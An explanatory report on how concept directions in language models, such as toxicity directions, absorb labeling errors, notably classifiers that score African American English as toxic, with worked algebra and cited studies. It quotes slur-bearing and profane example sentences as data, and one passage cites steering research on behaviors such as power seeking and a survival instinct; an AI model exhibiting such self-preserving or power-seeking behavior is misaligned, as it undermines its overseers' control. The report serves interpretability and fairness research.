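# How concept directions in language models inherit the errors of their labels

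## Concepts, labels and directions inside a language model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track what the text is about. A concept direction is a vector that researchers compute from these numbers to represent one concept, such as toxicity, honesty or sentiment. To find it, they run the model on examples labeled as having or lacking the concept and compare the numbers it produces for the two groups. The labels come from human annotators, a classifier or another language model. All of these make mistakes, and some repeatedly make the same mistake about the same people's speech.

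"Wussup, n\*gga!" is a friendly greeting in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective, a toxicity classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, gave the greeting a toxicity score of 90% and "What's up, bro!" a score of 7%. In a pair without a slur, "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95% and "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. AAE speakers don't hear either AAE phrase as toxic. Jigsaw had trained Perspective on the judgments of crowdworkers who saw the text but no information about its author.

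Those scores are seven years old, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. The problem is still current in other tools. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, took a prompt describing a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it and had a language model rewrite it in AAE. The score from NSFW-T, an open-source filter for image generators, went from 0.07 to 0.69. Over 2,400 harmless prompts, the share that the filter wrongly flagged rose from 15.6% to 32.4%. (Filters do not all err this way. OpenAI's moderation tool missed slightly more of the harmful prompts when they were in AAE.)

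Researchers commonly use such a classifier's scores to find a toxicity direction. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, for example, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) built theirs from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text snippets with toxicity scores from Perspective. They put snippets at or above the 60th percentile of the scores in a toxic pool and those at or below the 40th in a non-toxic one. Had the two greetings been in the collection, the AAE one would almost certainly have landed in the toxic pool and "What's up, bro!" in the non-toxic one. The numbers the model computes for a friendly greeting would then have counted as evidence of how it represents toxicity. One such greeting among the 128 toxic examples the team drew would hardly matter, but a classifier that regularly scores AAE high puts many AAE snippets in the toxic pool.

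### Activations and directions

A model of this kind splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations or hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and each list contains several thousand numbers. Getting a single list per text therefore requires choosing a layer and a position. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that the usual choices are to take the last token's list, which draws on all the text before it, or to average the lists of many tokens.

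A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. The idea that concepts correspond to directions in that space is called the linear representation hypothesis. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of the word "Paris", whose representation could be a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball. Models probably have many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can be only roughly perpendicular, and a score for one concept may slightly reflect neighboring concepts too.

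The hypothesis holds quite well for some concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts chosen in advance and found, across six models, that the directions detected their concepts in ordinary chat and web text and changed what the models wrote. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects enough counterexamples to refute the claim that every concept is a direction. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The survey also describes a case in which the result depended on how the researchers wrote the labels. A model trained on records of the board game Othello seemed to have a poor linear representation of the board when the labels were "black" and "white", with accuracy between 62% and 75%. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers changed the labels to "mine"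 and "yours".

Dialect seems to have a usable direction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a dialect direction in models of 14 to 70 billion parameters and used it to make them continue African American English text in the same dialect instead of drifting into Standard American English. A procedure that searches the activations for toxicity could therefore also pick up dialect.

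### Computing a direction from labels

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Run the positive examples through the model and average their activations at the chosen layer, do the same for the negative examples, and subtract:

v = (mean activation of the positives) − (mean activation of the negatives)

A new text x with activation h(x) then receives a score, which is the length of its projection onto v:

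score(x) = h(x) · v / ‖v‖

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A higher score means the text lies further in the direction of the positives.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first rises with hostility and the second with features of AAE. The labeler marks two texts as toxic, a threat in mainstream English at (1, 0) and a friendly AAE greeting at (0, 1), and marks two bland remarks at (0, 0) as non-toxic. The toxic mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the non-toxic mean is (0, 0), so v = (0.5, 0.5). A new, harmless AAE sentence at (0, 1) and a new threat at (1, 0) both score 0.71. If there were nine threats for every mislabeled greeting, v would be (0.9, 0.1), and the harmless sentence would score 0.11 and the threat 0.99.

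Real activations have no single number for hostility, but the mechanism is the same. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out in their work on directions for correct and incorrect computer code, the difference in means keeps every property that differs on average between the two groups. Their incorrect programs differed from the correct ones in variable names and style as well as in the bug. Careful pairing is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee a better direction. When Ribeiro and colleagues made pairs that differed only in the bug, the resulting directions were no better, and on one benchmark a direction that separated these pairs well did not work for ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs.

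The other common method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the activation. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "toxic" if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and the final weights form a direction. Probes can be very accurate. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained them on sentences from company reports and news that three experts had labeled as about environmental matters or not. The best probe matched the experts' labels 95.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% for a model that other researchers had trained specifically for the task.

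Unlike the difference in means, a probe can give little weight to a property that does not help it predict the labels. But when the labeler reacts to dialect, dialect helps predict the labels, so training will push the probe to use it.

### Four uses

Researchers and developers do four main things with a direction once they have it.

- Monitoring means computing the score while a model reads or writes and acting on high values, for instance by raising an alarm, without changing the model.
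- Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, h ← h + λv, where a positive λ pushes the output toward the concept and a negative λ pushes it away.
- Retraining means changing the model's weights for good, with the direction's score as part of the training target or as the rule for choosing training data.
- Erasing means altering the activations so that nobody can predict the concept's labels from them any longer; the simplest attempt subtracts from each activation the part that lies along v.

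The harm a bad direction does depends a good deal on how it is used. A monitor that flags greetings in African American English (AAE) annoys and may silence the people who write them, but it leaves the model's ability to handle AAE intact. Using the same direction to retrain the model or to erase a concept from it could damage that ability.

### From concept to grade

Each of these projects follows the same steps. Researchers start with a target concept, which is what they mean to capture. A labeling rule turns the concept into something a labeler can apply, and the labeler produces labels. Researchers derive a direction from the labels, someone uses the direction, and someone grades the outcome. The table shows these steps for the toxicity experiment by Deshpande and colleagues, with the AAE greeting as a hypothetical example.

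| Step | In the experiment | The greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept | Toxic language, which a safety detector should catch | Friendly, so not an instance |
| Labeling rule | Toxic at or above the 60th percentile of scores, non-toxic at or below the 40th | Scores 90%, almost certainly above the cut |
| Labels | 1,500 toxic and 1,500 non-toxic examples | Toxic |
| Direction | Difference in means over 128 pairs, plus three other methods | Its activation enters the toxic average |
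| Use | Steering a model toward toxicity, to write training text for a detector | The steered text may pick up features of AAE |
| Grading | The same rule labels the detector's test examples | A detector that flags it earns a point |

In the last row, a mistake in the labeling rule recurs in the test labels, so it looks like success. The experiment did have a check from another source, a separate language model that judged how toxic the steered text was. The experiment's purpose was to find out whether steering makes good training data, and a consistent standard may be enough for that. But its scores can't show whether that standard is right about AAE.

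Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, describe the same loop on a larger scale. They reviewed 241 papers and found that researchers had used Perspective to label data, filter training text and grade the finished models. Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. A friendly hello would not drive people out, so the greeting's score is an error even by the tool's own definition.

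### Readable, used, valid

Claims about concept directions run together three questions that need separate evidence.

Probe accuracy measures whether the labels can be read from the activations. Lee and colleagues define a concept as linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, over a given body of text, if some linear function of the activations predicts the labels with an average error below a stated tolerance. In their formula, the labels are a function that assigns each text its correct answer, and the researcher supplies that function. If the researcher uses Perspective's scores as the labels, the result is a finding about those scores, because the target concept enters the formula only through the labels.

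To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations along the direction and see whether the output changes as expected. Information that can be read from the activations may not affect the output. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) studied a model that solves mathematics problems and found vectors that showed whether a text was about, say, induction, but did not make the model write about induction. A separate vector did control the writing of the word. Removing it from newly written text lowered the rate at which the model wrote the word by 0.33 to 0.41 relative to a control, but the model still expressed the idea in other words. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) computed a difference-in-means direction for toxicity from a large set of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. When the researchers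 removed this direction, the model stopped refusing outright but still would not produce toxic text, and they concluded that they had no valid direction for toxicity.

The third question, and the subject of this report, is whether the labels match the target concept. Good answers to the other two questions do not establish that match. A model could accurately represent the patterns in Perspective's scores and rely on them in everything it writes, but the direction would still represent those patterns, including any that differ from the target concept.

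*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a little algebra to show why accuracy is weak evidence. Let T be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for texts without it, and let N be 1 or 0 for some unrelated property. Suppose one score is T and another is T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. Under the second score, every text with the concept gets at least 1 and every text without it gets at most α. Both scores therefore rank every text with the concept above every text without it, so both are perfect by the usual measure, even though the second also depends on N.

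In an experiment with online comments, Klein arranged the training data so that 90% of the toxic comments mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people and 90% of the non-toxic ones did not. The most accurate probes then tended to rank harmless comments about those groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. When Klein balanced the training data, most of the effect went away.

That remedy works because Klein could assume the labels were correct. The probes had learned from an unbalanced sample, and a better sample corrected them. It would not correct wrong labels. Even if a researcher balanced AAE and other English across the toxic and non-toxic groups, the greeting would still be in the toxic group, along with whatever wording triggered the classifier. Testing the direction on new examples would not reveal the mistake if the same classifier labeled them.

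## Who and what supplies the labels

The kinds of labeling errors to expect depend on who or what assigns the labels. Labels can come from crowdworkers, classifiers, other language models or the model under study. None of these has the same information as a participant in the conversation, and each applies a rule that may differ from the target concept.

### Crowd annotators

Perspective grew out of a project on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowdworkers whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack or harassment. Fewer than 1% of randomly chosen comments did, so the team took about two thirds of its sample from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. At least ten workers judged each comment.

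The team tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement. That makes the data consistent, but people who share a misunderstanding also agree. Workers also had to pass a ten-question test, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 70% lost the job. Because the researchers wrote the test, it could not distinguish careless workers from those who honestly disagreed with the researchers' reading of the comments.

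Workers could also answer that the attack was "being reported or quoted", as when somebody complains that Bob insulted Henri. Wulczyn and colleagues collected these answers but did not use them, so a complaint that repeats an insult could count as an attack, like the insult itself. Agreement among the workers was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

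When seven of ten workers call a comment an attack, recording that share keeps information that the single label "attack" loses. In one study, classifiers trained on the share of workers who saw an attack predicted even the majority verdict better than classifiers trained on the majority verdict itself. But computing a difference in means requires two groups, so researchers have to split the comments at some threshold share. A comment just above the threshold then counts as much as one that every worker called an attack.

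Jigsaw later released a much larger collection called Civil Comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million comments from online forums, which workers rated as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, 3 to 10 people saw most comments. Workers also labeled 450,000 of the comments with the identities they mentioned. They rated 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Much of that gap presumably reflects real abuse, but one can't tell from the labels how much comes from the way workers react to the topic. Borkan and colleagues' own tests of bias assume that the labels are reliable, and they acknowledge that this is a significant assumption which does not always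 hold.

Some of the labels appear to be plainly wrong. For *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (2025), Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues had data science students relabel 1,983 Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition. Their labels mostly agreed with Jigsaw's, but Jigsaw's data marked 155 comments as toxic that the students found neither toxic nor vulgar. The team reviewed 50 of these and judged 14 harmless and 12 open to reasonable disagreement. Another 8 were toxic only under a broader definition, for example because they accused someone of lying. The rest mostly involved vulgarity, slang or missing context. These counts don't give an error rate for the whole dataset, because the team deliberately picked milder comments and the students, mostly young Eastern Europeans, have their own blind spots.

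### Perspective

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues trace some of its errors to a gap between two definitions. The annotation scheme uses the same two conditions as the public definition but requires only one of them:

public definition: rude AND likely to make people leave

annotation scheme: rude OR likely to make people leave

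A worker may well call a message full of swearing between two friends rude, even though both friends enjoy it and nobody will leave the conversation. The message is then toxic under the annotation scheme but not under the public definition. Every comment that meets the public definition also meets the scheme's looser rule, so the mismatch can only increase the number of comments labeled toxic.

It is hard to know how many labels this affected. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a later rating study by researchers from Google and Jigsaw, gave raters the public definition, so the looser rule may not have applied in every round of labeling. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the public definition. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, which suggests that toxic content leads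 some people to stay longer.

Perspective scores a short text by itself, without the speaker, the person addressed or the earlier conversation. Wulczyn and colleagues had made the same choice for their Wikipedia classifier because it let anyone test the classifier by typing in a sentence and allowed it to work on other sites. But a sentence then gets the same score whether a friend or a stalker sent it. Context can also make a comment look worse. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that annotators judged more of the samples toxic when they could see the context. We should therefore expect a labeler without context to miss some harm and also to see harm that isn't there.

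Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they worked. Outsiders can measure that Perspective scores African American English (AAE) too high, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, but can't tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw.

The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers. Deshpande and colleagues used a collection called RealToxicityPrompts for their toxicity direction. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored this collection, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Two teams using the same texts, language model and method could therefore get different directions if they obtained their scores in different years. Deshpande and colleagues were partly protected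 because they split the snippets by percentile, so a drop in scores would affect their labels only if it changed the ranking.

Jigsaw normalized its toxicity scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, which is far from the proportion in real discussions. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that nine people in ten would object. Researchers have had to choose their own cutoff, and many papers don't report it.

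Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool as a reason for closing Perspective and offers no direct help with switching to another service. After December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to score a new text or check an old score. To preserve some of the scores, Hartmann and colleagues have released those for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, and they have asked Jigsaw to publish the model versions and annotation guidelines. Perspective's judgments will remain in the datasets that already contain them, and researchers can still compute directions from those datasets.

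### Detoxify and guard models

Detoxify, the most popular open replacement for Perspective, is a set of free classifiers whose developers trained them on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and the crowdworkers' application of it. A researcher who switches from Perspective to Detoxify can keep a copy and run it indefinitely, but still relies on largely the same definition. In the documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, Detoxify's developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". If both classifiers give a friendly greeting a high score, their agreement is weak evidence that the greeting is toxic.

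Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that developers train to sort text into safe and unsafe according to a policy written in the prompt. A researcher who wants quotations and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly way) to count as harmless can write that into the policy. The later discussion of tests on slurs covers how well the models follow it. The prompt in effect defines the concept being labeled. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its model versions, so two papers that name the same guard model may have used labels for different concepts.

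### Language models as writers and judges

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a newer approach that doesn't collect comments. It produces persona vectors, which are directions for personality traits. The researcher describes a trait in ordinary language, and an automatic procedure turns that description into two groups of activations. The persona vector is the difference between the groups' means.

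*From Stories to Features* used a similar idea for its 1,036 concepts. For each concept and its opposite, the researchers settled on one or two sentences of guidance, which language models had helped draft. Two other models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, then wrote a thousand stories for each concept and a thousand for its opposite. The stories came in pairs that shared a setting and characters, and generating all two million cost about $500.

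Here a story is labeled deceptive because a model was asked to write a deceptive story. This avoids some of the problems with crowdworkers' labels. There are no tired annotators, and the matched pairs hold constant much that would differ between real toxic and non-toxic comments. But the direction then depends on how the writing model portrays the concept. If a model asked for a hostile character tended to make that character speak AAE, the dialect would enter the positive average, and matching the setting would not remove it.

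Some evidence suggests that the directions depend partly on which model wrote the stories. The team computed directions separately from each model's stories and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity was about 0.87. It was higher, about 0.95, between directions from stories in one language and directions from stories in the other four. Directions from one model's stories still sorted the other model's stories almost perfectly, so a test on held-out stories would have shown little sign of the difference.

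The direction also depends on which opposite researchers choose. The team points out that if researchers compare calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, they largely get a direction for pleasant feelings in general. If they compare it with anxiety, they get something closer to calm. The same would apply to toxicity, where "polite", "harmless" and "supportive" are all possible opposites and would probably give different directions, since a friendly greeting full of slang, for example, is harmless but not polite.

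Language models also act as judges. *From Stories to Features* checked its directions on real text by giving gpt-oss-120b the concept, the guidance and a text with the highest-scoring words marked, and having it rate whether those words expressed the concept. The judge used the same guidance as the writers, so its ratings could reveal a bad story or a bad direction, but not bad guidance. Language models also refuse some work. The model that drafted the prompts for the steering tests produced no usable ones for a pair about child sexual abuse material, and the team left that pair out. When a labeler refuses the worst material, labels are missing at the end of the scale where the concept is clearest.

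Swapping one judge for another changes a fair number of labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies, even when they came from the same developer. The models were fairly small or old, and the datasets came without detailed guidelines, so newer models with a careful policy might agree more, though they could still agree on wrong labels.

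### The studied model's own answers

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave language models short arguments of two premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. To compute a direction for validity, they labeled each argument with the model's answer instead of the correct one, because they wanted to study the model's own judgments.

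It is the right choice for that purpose, but a poor way to find a direction for logical validity as logicians mean it. The argument "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Answering without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B classified 32.5% of such arguments as valid, and 39% of valid arguments with false conclusions as invalid. The group it classified as valid therefore contained too many believable conclusions, so the difference in means would reflect believability as well as validity.

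The directions for validity and plausibility were similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.53 and 0.64. Mislabeled examples can't fully explain this. Qwen2.5-32B answered about 95% of the questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning, up from 82%, so its labels were mostly right, but the similarity still fell within that range. The model itself seems to represent the two concepts similarly.

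### Carelessness, unclear instructions and real disagreement

Annotators disagree for several reasons, and not all of them are noise. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). The effects were much weaker for posts in African American English (AAE). Scores on the same scale had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating these posts racist and no significant correlation with rating them offensive. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist.

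Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts. The studies asked for personal opinions and did not define toxicity, so strict guidelines might have reduced the variation in ratings. In a small pilot, Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated slightly more with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by people who scored low (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

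One remedy is to hire annotators from the communities that the comments are about. Goyal and colleagues collected ratings for 25,500 news comments from African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who belonged to neither. On average the groups differed very little, and the African American raters' overall toxicity ratings weren't significantly different from the control group's. On about 12% of the comments, however, the average rating from one or both communities differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of that must be chance, since each average came from only five people. But 71% of these comments mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups agreed. The community raters scored some comments as more toxic than the control group did, and others as less toxic. Using in-group annotators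 therefore changes which comments count as toxic, with little effect on the overall rate.

Ratings alone don't show why people disagree. Oesterling and colleagues tried to recover the reasons from a dataset in which 123 people had each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They first listed concepts that might occur, such as "user: asks for advice", and had a language model mark which were present in each conversation. For each annotator, they then found a simple rule of the form "unsafe if A and B both occur, or if C occurs" that reproduced the annotator's labels. Finally, they compared each annotator's rule with one for safety experts' labels.

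Annotators were told to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation as unsafe when the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had answered properly. Others had to decide for themselves whether changing the subject is an acceptable response to a harmful remark, because the instructions did not cover it. Some differences between groups look like differences in values. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, and older annotators tended to accept it. The rules are approximations, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or any other trait caused a judgment.

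Adding annotators reduces random errors. If each of five people independently gets a clear case wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 6% of cases, and with eleven people it is wrong in about 1%. But if 60% of the available annotators misread the instructions in the same way, a majority of five will be wrong 68% of the time and a majority of eleven 75% of the time. More votes then make the wrong label look more certain, and better instructions would fix the problem.

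Labeling mistakes seem to account for a minority of the closest votes. Pachinger and colleagues examined 60 comments on which their student annotators had split three to two. Seven were plainly insults or incitement and four were plainly harmless, so somebody had mislabeled each of these. In 46 of the 60, the team found something that readers could reasonably interpret differently.

When people understand the task and still disagree, quality control cannot produce a correct label. Someone has to decide and state whose judgment the target concept refers to. Rewriting the instructions can involve the same decision, because a clearer rule about changing the subject has to favor one group's view of it. Majority voting also settles whose judgment counts, but without anyone stating it. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall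 majority had rated safe.

Another option is to keep the classifier unchanged and let each user choose the score above which it flags text. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, setting a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86%. Concept directions could also have personal thresholds, which may be enough for people who differ only in how easily they are offended. But changing the threshold doesn't change how the direction ranks texts. If it scores a friendly greeting in AAE as more toxic than a politely worded insult, any threshold that lets the greeting through also lets the insult through.

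## How labeling errors become part of a direction

Mislabeled texts in African American English (AAE) can pull a toxicity direction toward the dialect. How far they pull it depends on the kind of error, the mix of texts and how researchers compute the direction. A small model is enough to calculate these effects.

### A model with two properties

Give each text two yes-or-no properties. H is 1 if the text harms people and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the text is in AAE and 0 if it is in standard English. Assume that each property adds a fixed vector to the activation h:

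h = H m_H + D m_D + noise

Here m_H is what harm adds and m_D is what AAE adds. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses paired AAE and standard inputs to find a dialect direction, which is an estimate of the direction of m_D.

A labeler gives each text a label L, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. The average of a yes-or-no property over a group is the share of the group that has it. The mean activation of the texts labeled toxic is therefore P(H|L=1) m_H + P(D|L=1) m_D, where P(H|L=1) is the share of them that are harmful and P(D|L=1) is the share in AAE. Subtracting the same expression for the texts labeled non-toxic gives the difference in means:

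v = [P(H|L=1) − P(H|L=0)] m_H + [P(D|L=1) − P(D|L=0)] m_D

The noise cancels out if the groups are large and its average is the same in both, but dialect cancels out only if African American English (AAE) is equally common in texts labeled toxic and non-toxic.

### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of the texts are in AAE and that 20% of the texts in each dialect are harmful. The labeler catches 90% of the harmful texts in both dialects, but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless standard texts and 25% of the harmless AAE texts. These rates are invented. For 1,000 texts they give:

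| Texts | Number | Labeled toxic | Labeled non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, AAE | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Harmful, standard | 160 | 144 | 16 |
| Harmless, AAE | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Harmless, standard | 640 | 32 | 608 |
| All | 1,000 | 252 | 748 |

Of the 252 texts labeled toxic, 180 are harmful and 76 are in AAE. Of the 748 labeled non-toxic, 20 are harmful and 124 are in AAE. So

v = (180/252 − 20/748) m_H + (76/252 − 124/748) m_D ≈ 0.69 m_H + 0.14 m_D

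With correct labels, v would equal m_H. The labeler classifies 908 of the 1,000 texts correctly, but its errors give dialect a fifth of the weight of harm in v.

The damage this does depends on the lengths of m_H and m_D. Suppose the two vectors are perpendicular. If both have length 1, a harmful standard text has a projection of 0.69 (before dividing by the length of v) and a harmless AAE text has one of 0.14, so the harmful text still ranks higher. If m_D instead has length 3, the harmless AAE text's projection rises to about 1.22 and exceeds the harmful text's. The increase is ninefold because the length of m_D enters the projection twice, once through v and once through the activation of the text being scored.

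The ranking reverses once m_D is more than about 2.25 times as long as m_H. The ratio of three used here is an assumption, but it is plausible. Dialect can affect most of the words in a text and an insult only one or two, so averaging over all the tokens could easily leave a larger trace of dialect than of harm.

### Why a probe gives a different answer

A linear probe trained on the same labels does better here. Take the simplest kind, least squares, which chooses the weights that make the average squared gap between its output and the label as small as possible. With no noise and unlimited data, its output is

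0.06 + 0.81 H + 0.16 D

Because harm is equally common in both dialects, we can read the weights off the table. The labeler marks 90% of harmful texts and 9% of harmless ones as toxic, a gap of 0.81. It marks 38% of AAE texts and 22% of standard ones as toxic, a gap of 0.16. A harmful standard text scores 0.87 and a harmless AAE text 0.22, regardless of the length of m_D. Harmful texts now score highest, but harmless AAE texts still score above harmless standard ones, so some of the labeler's error remains.

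To see where the difference comes from, suppose the activation is two numbers, with m_H = (1, 0) and m_D = (0, 3). The difference in means is (0.69, 0.41), and the probe's weights are (0.81, 0.05). An AAE text has a 3 in the second place, so a weight of 0.05 there is enough to add 0.16 to the output. The second number in the difference in means is large because the activations are large there.

For any number of dimensions, the least-squares weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension of the activations varies and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying v by Σ⁻¹ shrinks it along directions in which the activations vary a lot. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the same relation for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups. Most probes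 use logistic regression instead, but *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found in its experiments that the logistic regression direction is nearly the same when the groups are balanced and well separated.

Real probes fall short of this ideal because activations are noisy. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to both numbers in the example, the output becomes roughly 0.41 H + 0.14 D plus a constant, and the weight of dialect relative to harm rises from a fifth to more than a third. Dialect is the larger signal, so noise hides it less. As the noise grows, the probe's direction approaches the difference in means. Researchers also commonly use regularization, a penalty on large weights that helps prevent overfitting, and it has a similar effect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used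 it, but first rescaled the activations to equal variance, which evens out some differences in length.

A direction that detects a concept better can be worse for steering. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain that when a concept's vector is not perpendicular to another property's vector, a probe tilts away from the direction in which the model represents the concept. The tilt helps the probe classify by cancelling interference from the other property. When they steered LLaMA-2-13B with directions for true and false statements about cities, the difference in means moved the model's verdicts on false statements 77% of the way to its verdicts on true ones, while the logistic probe moved them 13% of the way. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the results were nearly equal (58% and 55%). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be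 nearly perpendicular, though not if both vectors have lengths close to 1.

### Equal and differential errors

Now let the labeler make the same number of mistakes but spread them evenly, flagging 9% of harmless texts in each dialect. It still wrongly flags 72 texts and misses 20. The share of harmful texts in each label group is the same as before, but AAE now makes up 20% of both groups, so

v ≈ 0.69 m_H

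The vector is shorter than m_H but points in exactly the same direction. It ranks texts just as correct labels would, and using a larger multiple when steering makes up for the lost length. Differential labeling error, meaning error at different rates in different groups of texts, rotates the direction. We can therefore learn little about the direction from a labeler's overall accuracy, which is 90.8% in both versions of the example.

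Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested something close to this contrast. They computed difference-in-means directions for six behaviors, such as power seeking and a survival instinct, from 800 pairs of responses with and without the behavior. In one test they swapped the labels in a random fraction of the pairs. Swapping a fraction ε should multiply v by 1 − 2ε, so swapping 20% of the pairs should leave 60% of its length. The measured vectors did become much shorter, but their direction hardly changed, and steering got noticeably worse only when more than about 20% of the pairs were wrong.

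In another test, they replaced some of the pairs with examples of a different behavior. This turned the vector toward that behavior, and steering with it also induced some of that behavior, except in a few cases with the two larger models (both about 7 billion parameters). Anderson and colleagues warn that such a change may go unnoticed because steering toward the intended behavior still works fairly well. A direction that mixes harm and AAE could go unnoticed for the same reason.

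They also tried a more robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the rest. It repaired much of the damage from swapped labels and from behaviors unlike the intended one. When the other behavior resembled the intended one, it sometimes discounted the good examples and made things worse. I doubt it would help much with dialect. In the example, 76 of the 252 texts labeled toxic are in AAE, and 36 of those really are harmful, so distance from the average is a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

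### Correct labels and a skewed sample

Dialect can enter a direction without any labeling error. If every label is correct, L equals H, and the weight of m_D is the share of AAE among harmful texts minus its share among harmless ones. Suppose 40% of the collected AAE texts and 15% of the standard ones are harmful, perhaps because somebody searched for AAE examples with a list of slurs, and AAE makes up 40% of the harmful texts and 15% of the harmless ones. Then v = m_H + 0.25 m_D, which contains more dialect relative to harm than the biased labeler produced in the even sample. Labeling errors at equal rates in both dialects would shrink both terms by the same factor, so the direction of v would not change.

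We can call it a sampling correlation when the concept goes together with something else in the collected examples. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a simple case from image generation. If the examples for an age direction contrast young women with old men, steering toward old age also turns women into men.

The effect can be severe. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. All their labels were correct, but 95% of the singular subjects in the training examples stood alone, as in "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones came with a relative clause, such as "that the father visits". In GPT-2, the difference in means classified 93.3% of new examples correctly when they had the same skew, 50.0% when they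 had no skew, and 6.0% when the skew was reversed. It was evidently detecting relative clauses. A logistic probe did little better, with 93.2%, 56.6% and 19.2% on the same three tests.

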